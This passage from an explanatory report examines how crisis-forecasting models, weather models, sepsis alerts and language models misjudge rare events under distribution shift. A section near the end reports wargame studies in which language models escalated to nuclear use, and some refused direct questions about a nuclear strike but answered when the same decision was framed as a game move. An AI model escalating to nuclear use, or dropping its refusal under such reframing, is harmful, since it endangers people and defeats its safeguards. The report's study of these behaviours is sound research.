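| Shift in the relation | 20 | 10% | 10% | 100 | 10 |

If protests spread but are no more dangerous than before, the model's forecasts rise with the number of wars and stay correct. If the base rate rises, the model still ranks countries correctly, but its probabilities add up to only a fifth of the number of wars. In the last row, wars start for reasons unrelated to protests, such as foreign meddling, so the ranking becomes useless too.

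A shift in the relation can also make forecasts too high. If governments learned to settle protests peacefully, the old model would still give a 25 per cent risk to countries no longer in much danger.

Real shifts usually combine more than one kind, and the same event can be a different kind of shift for different models. The Arab Spring of 2011 would have been at least partly a shift in the inputs for a model with up-to-date data on protests. The PRIO model's predictors change slowly, so the risk rose while its inputs barely changed, and the model missed the wars in Libya and Syria.

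### When crises become ten times as common

A rise in the base rate has an exact effect on the probabilities if nothing else changes. The formula that corrects for rebalanced training data works here too, with the old base rate as the share of events in the training data and the new one as the true rate. If the base rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the odds of a crisis rise by the same factor in every case:

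(0.10/0.90) / (0.01/0.99) = 11.

A score of 5 per cent means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 11 gives odds of 0.58, which is a probability of 0.58/1.58, or about 37 per cent.

| Score from the old model | Actual risk at the new base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 50% | 92% |

A model that was perfectly calibrated before the change now understates every risk. The first claim in the opening section, that the probabilities are too low on average, is therefore true here, but not because the training data contained few events.

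The alarms change less than the probabilities. Because crises and quiet periods look the same as before, a fixed threshold still flags the same share of each. For Ulfelder's hypothetical model, with 80 per cent accuracy in both groups, 1,000 cases would give these results:

| Base rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 198 | 4% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 180 | 31% |

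Recall stays at 80 per cent, but there are ten times as many misses, and each alarm is far more likely to be right. A government that wants to act whenever the risk is at least 10 per cent should therefore now act on any score of 1 per cent or more. If it keeps waiting for a score of 10 per cent, it will get too few alarms.

Forecasters can correct the probabilities once they know the new base rate. With 150 countries, a rise from 1 to 10 per cent means about 15 new wars a year instead of one or two. Anyone would notice that within the year, but many of the wars would already have begun. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent could take years to confirm, as an earlier section showed.

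The error reverses when crises become rarer. Conventional wars became less frequent after 1950, so a model that relied on the earlier rate would have overstated the risk for decades.

### Beyond the range of the training data

A shift in the inputs is harmless only if the model has learned the right risk for the new cases, and its training data may contain nothing like them. If a model was trained on countries where food prices rose by at most 50 per cent in a year, and prices then double, its forecast depends mainly on how that type of model extrapolates beyond its training data.

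A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether prices rose by more than 40 per cent, and gives every case in the same final group the same forecast. The forecast therefore stays constant beyond the last dividing line, and forests and boosted trees level off as well. But a logistic regression continues the trend in its score. The table compares a logistic regression whose score is −5 + 0.05 × the percentage rise in prices with a tree that divides the same cases at 10 and 40 per cent.

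| Rise in food prices | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 50% (highest in the training data) | 7.6% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 6% |
| 200% | 99% | 6% |

The two models roughly agree within the range of the training data but give completely different warnings outside it, and the data cannot show which is right. Doubled food prices might bring down governments, or the effect might level off because aid arrives.

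Sometimes the trend continues beyond the training data. *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning* (2026) tested four kinds of model on the masses of particles made of quarks. A neural network had the smallest error outside the training range, and its advantage for heavy particles came from those with a second heavy quark. Each heavy quark adds mass, and the network could extend that trend. The tree-based models' predictions stayed flat beyond the last threshold they had learned.

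A standard random forest that forecasts deaths also cannot predict a toll higher than the highest in its training data, because its forecast is an average of past tolls. If the worst month in the data had 10,000 deaths, the forest cannot forecast 20,000, whatever the inputs are. The fourth claim, that forecasts understate the size of a crisis, must therefore hold for this type of model whenever a crisis's death toll exceeds the highest in the data.

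### Neural networks can become certain or fall back on the average

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of neural network becomes almost completely certain if its inputs are extreme enough. The units in these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. The outermost regions are unbounded, so the same formula applies however extreme the input becomes.

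Suppose a model of war and peace gives a score of −4 at the edge of the data, which means a 1.8 per cent risk of war. If the score rises by 1 with each step away from the data, it reaches 6 after ten steps and the risk is 99.8 per cent. If the score falls by 1 with each step instead, the risk after ten steps is less than one in a million. The theorem applies to almost every direction away from the data, but it does not determine whether the model will be falsely certain of war or of peace.

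Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that networks often become less certain when given unfamiliar data. They tested image and text models on eight data sets, with changes such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. They measured how unfamiliar the new data were by training a small model to tell them apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions came to a single constant answer, which was roughly the best a network could give without using the input. For a model that predicts probabilities and minimises log loss, that answer is the share of each outcome in the training data.

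Kang and colleagues traced this to the way a network processes unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant. The weights respond mainly to patterns that were common in training, so an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal, which shrinks further with each layer. The constants then largely determine the output, and they tend to produce the best single answer the network could give if it ignored its input.

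If a crisis-warning network were given data from a completely new kind of emergency, its forecast would drift towards the share of crises in its training data, however dangerous the new situation was. This would usually make the forecast too low. If 1 per cent of the training cases were crises, the forecast would drift towards 1 per cent. But if the forecaster had rebalanced the data so that half the cases were crises, the forecast would drift towards 50 per cent and probably raise an alarm.

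How a network behaves on unfamiliar data also depends on what it predicts. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always naming the same one of ten categories would earn −3.5 on average, so the best constant choice is to decline. As the images became noisier, these networks declined more often, while ordinary classifiers never did. A forecaster could use the same idea to have a warning system refer unfamiliar cases to a human analyst.

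The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues' proof requires inputs that can grow without limit. Prices, refugee numbers and death counts can grow very large, but pixel brightness has a maximum, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Kang and colleagues studied inputs with very many dimensions, mostly images, that were strange in pattern rather than extreme in size. A network that reads newspaper articles is therefore more likely to fall back on the average, while one that uses a few economic figures is more likely to become overconfident. This is only a rough guide, because Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool a network, and could not say exactly when predictions drift toward the average.

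Later work shows that how a network extrapolates also depends on its design. According to *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026), networks whose units use ReLU or a smoother version called GELU eventually continue in a straight line, while networks that use the S-shaped function tanh level off. None of the standard networks or variants in its tests could extrapolate across a phase transition, where the behaviour of a physical system changes abruptly. A society that slides from protest into war may undergo a similarly abrupt change.

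Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that a GELU network's predictions kept growing in both directions, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. They also tested ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose disagreement is supposed to reveal uncertainty. On inputs far from the training data, the ensembles were confidently wrong about cases that a model with the correct formula could answer. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that a prediction is safe just because several networks agree on it.

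### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather is a much better test of extrapolation than war, because it has millions of measurements and the same physical laws apply everywhere. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours. They repeat this step to forecast several days ahead.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the AI weather model FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Nobody can test a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so they left real storms out of the model's training data to make them unprecedented for the model.

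They started with weather data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. For comparison, they also used the full data and a version with a quarter removed at random but all the strong storms kept. One more version lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and another only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five data sets.

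The test consisted of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of it with each version of the model, from slightly different starting conditions. When the model was trained on the full data, or on data with storms removed at random, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals in almost all the forecasts, although about a day late. When it was trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened in every forecast, and the pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

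For all 20 storms, the model predicted weakening even when a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data. None of the forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The version trained without strong storms was about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A government relying on it would have known the storm's path but prepared for a much weaker storm.

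The model did better when it had learned from strong storms in other ocean basins. Versions trained without strong storms from just one basin predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. But training on similarly low pressures outside the tropics did not help, probably because storms there get their energy differently.

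This matters for conflict forecasting because a country's first war may resemble earlier wars elsewhere, in which case a model that pools data from many countries could give a useful warning. A kind of conflict that no country has had before would be more like the missing Category 5 storms. The analogy is limited, though, because cyclones follow the same physics in every ocean, and countries may differ from each other much more.

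Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one type of extreme. A later result suggests that some models can produce events more extreme than those they were trained on. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) trained a model to generate realistic rainstorms after withholding the longest and most intense ones, and many of the generated storms fell in the withheld range. Such storms could help planners decide how high to build a flood wall, but generating them is easier than forecasting when a particular storm will become extreme.

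### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a study first released in 2025, used real records instead of hiding data. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a European model that calculates the weather from physical equations. A record was any value beyond the extreme for that place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. (These are not separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places.)

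Across all weather in 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest for forecasts of a few days. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as though the forecasts had a soft limit near the previous extreme. All the AI models tended to make mistakes on the same events. The results for 2018 were similar.

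Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration, as Lerch and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also counted false alarms and looked at cases in which the forecasts themselves exceeded the old record. HRES still performed better.

In October 2026, however, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this comparison was unfair. The three AI models learned by minimising squared error, so each forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES produces one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 40 degrees and the record is 39. The mean is 38, so a perfect forecast of the mean doesn't predict a record, although the chance of one is 50 per cent. If the temperature reaches 40, this forecast is two degrees too low. Over many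 such days, a single realistic simulation for each day would predict a record half the time, which gives the right number of records, though often on the wrong days.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which give probabilities. They tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European physical ensemble and a version of it with a standard statistical correction, using temperatures over land in 2022.

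| Forecast | Share of heat records above every run in the ensemble | Records that occurred for each one predicted, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 |

(The ranges in the middle column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.)

The physical ensemble understated the danger, since 48 per cent more records occurred than it predicted. The statistical correction removed most of the complete misses but made the forecasts too high. Both AI systems predicted nearly the right number of records. Their three-day-ahead forecasts also improved the Brier score for records by 21 and 24 per cent over the uncorrected physical ensemble.

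The size of this advantage depends on which measurements the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against the second reconstruction, the AI systems were better at some forecast lengths and worse at others. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, though by a smaller margin. About half the station records were still above every AI run, while 62 to 63 per cent were above every run of the physical ensemble.

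The test covers one year and one kind of extreme, and a record in one place need not be new to a model. London's temperatures in July 2022 broke the local record but were ordinary for many hotter cities. Sun and colleagues found that a model could partly transfer what it had learned between oceans, so success with local heat records does not prove that these systems could forecast something without precedent anywhere. Wessel and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their objection also does not undermine the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues trained all their networks in the same way and changed only the data.

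AI ensembles do not solve the problem for cyclones either. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined 178 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. In 2025, the AI model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare. But it and the other AI system they tested on those storms both underestimated the strongest winds in short and medium-length forecasts. The physical ensemble's average error for peak winds stayed below 10 per cent.

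The training data may be part of the reason. The main reconstruction of past weather that these models learn from understates the strongest winds in cyclones. Developers had trained both systems further on more detailed data, but the systems still predicted winds close to those in the older reconstruction. Even a model that extrapolates perfectly can therefore understate an extreme because the records do. The same could happen with wars if the first reports undercount deaths.

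### Google Flu Trends

Many warning systems depend on data about human behaviour, which, unlike the weather, can change when people are afraid. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from the number of people searching for certain terms. It was meant to show current levels sooner than doctors' reports could.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of a new flu strain that began to spread around the world in spring 2009. It had learned from ordinary winter flu, and the pandemic arrived at an unusual time of year, when people may have searched for different things. Google then revised the model, and its estimates were too high for most of the period from 2011 to 2013.

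A change in how searches relate to illness could explain both errors. Suppose the model's estimates are based on 50 searches for every 100 people with flu. If people with flu search for other terms and the number falls to 25, the estimate will be half the true figure. If alarming news leads healthy people to search too and the number rises to 100, the estimate will be double the true figure. A change in how the search engine suggests terms could have the same effect even if people were no more worried or ill.

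Revising a model after a miss can also make it more prone to false alarms, because the revision fits the model to the event it missed, and the next one may be different. The record of Google Flu Trends is consistent with this but does not prove it, since the search engine and its users were changing at the same time.

### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

Hundreds of American hospitals use a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

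Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used the same threshold throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. These are the daily figures for all 24 hospitals together:

| Week | Patients | Alerts | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
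| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent.

One cause was that hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average. But cancellations alone could not have raised the total number of alerts, which would have stayed at about 953 a day even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set one off. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were more seriously ill or had a different illness.

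Wong and colleagues did not measure how many alerts were correct, so their figures cannot show that the model overstated the risk. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with Covid-19 during the first wave needed to move to intensive care or died, and many alerts may have identified people in real danger. If so, this was mostly a shift in the inputs, and the model responded correctly. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, and a patient with a viral infection may need different treatment.

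The model's accuracy was poor in a more ordinary period too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023. When only sepsis within six hours counted, the model's recall was 14.7 per cent and its precision 7.6 per cent, or about 550 correct alerts, 3,200 missed cases and 6,600 false alarms. In half the cases, the alert came no earlier than the sepsis.

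Accuracy also varies between hospitals, a form of distribution shift that requires no crisis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version in 227,091 hospital stays across four health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but its precision was low and it produced many alerts. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence some of the alerts.

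## Do language models understate or overstate rare crises?

Language models seem to overstate the risk of rare events more often than they understate it, but the evidence is thin. The most direct test used computer games. Nobody seems to have published how often real events happened after a model gave them a probability of 5 per cent or less. In one test on real conflicts, models raised many false alarms about some countries and missed every escalation in others.

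A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A forecaster can simply ask it how likely a civil war is in a certain country next year. Nobody has fitted it to a table of mostly peaceful country-years, so a shortage of events in such a table cannot explain its errors. Other influences could:

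- Its training text contains far more about wars and disasters than about quiet years, which could push its probabilities up. The coverage is also uneven. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted 64 English-language news articles per conflict event in Israel and 0.3 in Myanmar.
- Developers then train the model further to give answers that people approve of. If people prefer reassuring answers, its probabilities could become too low. If they prefer noncommittal ones, its probabilities could drift towards 50 per cent, which is far too high for a rare event.
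- Some developers also reward a model for forecasts that turn out to be right. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that one such model sometimes gave a probability of exactly zero to events that were unlikely but possible. Changes to the training made extreme forecasts much less common.

### Language models against skilled forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes an earlier round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from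 the superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. ForecastBench also takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives entrants the current market price. On those questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters well ahead in the spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. Cassi AI's system has since overtaken them. But in *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that as of 11 August none of the 527 forecasters in the benchmark, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price, and 442 had done worse.

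### Why good scores are weak evidence about rare events

Most forecasting tests contain few questions about events as unlikely as a new war in a peaceful country. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For questions that resolved after the Claude models' training data ended, forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes every time gave a Brier score of 0.216, which implies that about 32 per cent resolved "yes" (or, less plausibly, 68 per cent). The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192.

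If 100 of those 1,502 questions had concerned events with a true risk of 1 per cent, a model that overstated each risk tenfold, at 10 per cent, would have worsened its overall score by only about 0.0005. The Claude models' lead over the constant forecast was about 50 times as large. Only 34 of the questions were about geopolitics.

The Brier score barely penalizes errors at low probabilities, as an earlier section showed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly scores worse than one who has no skill on rare events but is moderately good on 50-50 questions.

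Training a model on forecasting questions could cause it to overstate rare risks. If it learned that about a third of such questions resolve "yes", the effect would resemble that of rebalanced training data.

The obvious check is to collect a model's real forecasts of 5 per cent or less and count how many of the events happened. Even telling a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent requires about 1,000 forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were worse calibrated than superforecasters typically are, but it used only 300 questions.

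### Rare events in simulated worlds

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used games to make up for the shortage of rare events. They ran 15 cities in Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity, and paused each city at two points. From each pause they replayed the future 1,000 times, so an event that occurred in 15 replays had a probability of about 1.5 per cent. They then gave 24 language models a written report on each city and asked for forecasts. They did the same with FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete.

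These are the results for events with a true probability above zero but no higher than 5 per cent:

| Game | Questions | Average true probability | Average forecast, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | 940 | 1.5% | 5% to 30% |
| FreeCiv | 300 | 2% | 13% to 34% |

Every model's average forecast was too high, though more capable models overstated the risk less in Micropolis.

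Some of this overstatement would happen to any forecaster with imperfect information, because Lee and colleagues selected the questions by their true probability. If half of a set of events have a 1 per cent risk, the other half have a 21 per cent risk, and a forecaster cannot tell them apart, the calibrated forecast for every event is 11 per cent. Anyone who looks only at the events with a 1 per cent risk will conclude that the forecaster overstates risk elevenfold. Judging forecasts only after disasters has the opposite effect and tends to make forecasters appear to understate risk.

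The FreeCiv results suggest that poor discrimination between likely and unlikely events was a large part of the problem. The forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19), and for events with a true probability between 5 and 95 per cent, every model's forecasts were too low on average. The forecasts were therefore too flat, overstating the smallest risks and understating the larger ones. Lee and colleagues also asked for the least reasoning each model allowed. In Micropolis, the size of the bias depended on how they asked for the forecast.

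### The size of a disaster

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can be worse at forecasting how large something will become. They showed models the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The more capable models projected the growth further, so their highest estimates were much too high after the epidemic peaked. When the growth was linear, more capable models did better.

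The pattern also appeared in real data on Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian consumer prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues had chosen these data because the growth stopped suddenly, which makes any extrapolation look excessive. But they also found the pattern in 1,339 series of measles cases from 1928 to 1962, which they had not chosen for that reason.

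Training models to give approved answers did not make them more cautious in the simulated epidemics. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after this training. It made the forecast error at least ten times larger in 41 per cent of the epidemics for the smaller model and in 63 per cent for the larger one.

Lee and colleagues found the opposite error. In FreeCiv, they asked models for a level that the outcome had a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded that level 56 per cent of the time. They report the same failure for measles. This is compatible with the earlier result, which compares stronger models with weaker ones, because Lee and colleagues' finding concerns the average model. A stronger model's high estimate can be further off in an ordinary measles season and still be too low in a severe one.

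In *LEAF* (2026), leading models also systematically avoided the extreme categories, "Strong Up" and "Strong Down", when forecasting stocks. In one test they often did worse than random guessing.

### When the training text contains the outcome

Past wars are a poor test for a language model if its training text includes reports about them. A model trained on text from 2025 has probably learned that war broke out in Sudan in April 2023. If a researcher asks it for a forecast as of March 2023, a high probability may reflect memory, which would hide the model's tendency to miss such wars.

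Telling a model to ignore what happened later does not fully stop that knowledge from affecting its forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on questions from before and after their training data ended. Instructing the models to use only information from before 2023 closed 48 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the two groups of questions, and only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics. Models designed for long reasoning had larger remaining gaps, even though their written reasoning rarely mentioned later events.

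The later questions might have been harder, so a second comparison used two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Some systems search for documents before they make a forecast, and researchers try to exclude anything published after the forecast date. *TEMPO* (2026) found that these date filters often worsened the leakage of later information, because the search still returned later material closely related to the question.

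### Forecasts of real conflicts

Nemkova compared two language models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, with a logistic regression in 22 countries. The task was to predict whether deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level. The test covered the latest 30 months for each country, or 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations. The published recall and precision figures imply these totals:

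| Forecaster | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, country and period only | 110 | 22 | 346 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, country and period only | 68 | 64 | 205 | 25% |
| Llama, with recent event counts | 42 | 90 | 159 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, with recent event counts | 24 | 108 | 130 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 78 | 54 | 178 | 30% |

When prompted with only a country's name and the period, the language models mostly predicted the same outcome for that country every month. Llama predicted escalation in every month for seven countries with little news coverage per conflict event, including Myanmar and Somalia. GPT-4o never predicted escalation for Belarus, Iran, Israel or Poland, so it missed the October 2023 escalation in Israel. It also missed all 11 escalations in Ethiopia.

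Nemkova then added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months. With these counts, both models raised fewer alarms and missed more escalations. GPT-4o's alarms were right 16 per cent of the time, worse than choosing cases at random, which would have been right 20 per cent of the time.

Nemkova attributes the pattern to uneven news coverage. But a peaceful country can have many articles per conflict event simply because it has few events. Belarus and Poland were mostly peaceful, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the lack of conflict rather than to the coverage.

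The comparison also favoured the regression because it used recent deaths, while the language models got either no recent figures or only event counts. Both models are now old. The test did not separate months before and after their training data ended, although a model that gives a country the same answer every month is unlikely to be relying on memories of particular months. Escalations made up a fifth of the cases, mostly in countries with ongoing violence, so the results provide little evidence about the first war in a peaceful country.

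An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025), also tested forecasts of death tolls. It reports that GPT-4's monthly forecasts were off by an average of 447 deaths in Ethiopia and 513 in Sudan. These averages don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and the training text may have included the outcomes. The results for Israel are also unreliable, because every figure for GPT-4 with news reports is identical to the one for Llama 2 without them.

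### Language models as players in a nuclear crisis

Other researchers have had language models advise or play governments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in those games escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

Nuclear use was much more common in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model chose a concession. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times.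 Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from random accidents that the game added to moves that were already extreme.

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for single decisions in 76 escalation scenarios. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in fewer than 2 per cent. On average, they chose threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

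The gap between 95 per cent and 2 per cent is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being to use nuclear weapons, almost half of the games would include nuclear use.

Neither figure estimates the risk of nuclear war, because choosing a move in a game differs from estimating a probability. A player may launch a weapon because the rules reward it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game. Several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Treated as a forecast, Payne's results would imply nuclear use in nearly every crisis between nuclear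 powers, but no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

Each model in Payne's games had to forecast its opponent's next move. On a scale where all-out nuclear war counts as 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude was nearly unbiased. But when a deadline approached and GPT-5.2 suddenly escalated, both opponents' forecasts were too low, even though both models readily used nuclear weapons themselves. In one game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a large tactical nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out nuclear war.

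## How do the people who receive the warnings change the balance of errors?

People who receive warnings dismiss some real ones and act on some false ones, so a ministry or hospital makes different errors from the warning system it uses. When an event is rare, people usually become less likely to act on a warning, because they search less carefully and get tired of false alarms. But sometimes they trust a computer too readily and repeat its mistakes.

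Ulfelder's hypothetical model flags 33 countries and catches four of five new wars. If a foreign ministry acts on half of the alarms, chosen at random, it will act on average before only two of the five wars. Skilled analysts might dismiss three quarters of the false alarms and one of the four real ones. The ministry would then act before three wars and intervene needlessly in about seven countries. Precision would rise from 12 to about 30 per cent, but the ministry would miss one more war than the model did.

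### People overlook rare targets

In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent did (cited in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

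The effect can be even larger for rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped images of known cancers into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, and the trained readers missed 30 per cent of them. Readers missed fewer of the same cancers in an experiment where half of the cases were cancers. The two settings differed in other ways too, but people would presumably try harder with what they believe are real patients.

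One early explanation was that people get used to pressing the "no target" key and press it by mistake. Later experiments let them correct such slips, and they still missed more of the rare targets. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed two other causes, and there is evidence for both:

- People stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements and more often never look directly at the target.
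- People demand more evidence before they report a target.

The second cause can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow has a 50 per cent chance of being a cancer when half of the patients have cancer. When only 1 per cent of patients do, the same shadow has a 1 per cent chance. Evans and her co-authors think that caution about very rare events is usually wise, though a reader who demands near certainty will miss many cancers. Stopping early is harder to defend, because the reader may never see evidence that is there. An analyst who only skims the news from peaceful countries could miss the start of a war in the same way.

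When targets are rare, people can become either more or less conservative about reporting them. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the usual pattern, in which both hits and false alarms fall, with one in which people begin to count doubtful cases as targets once clear ones become scarce.

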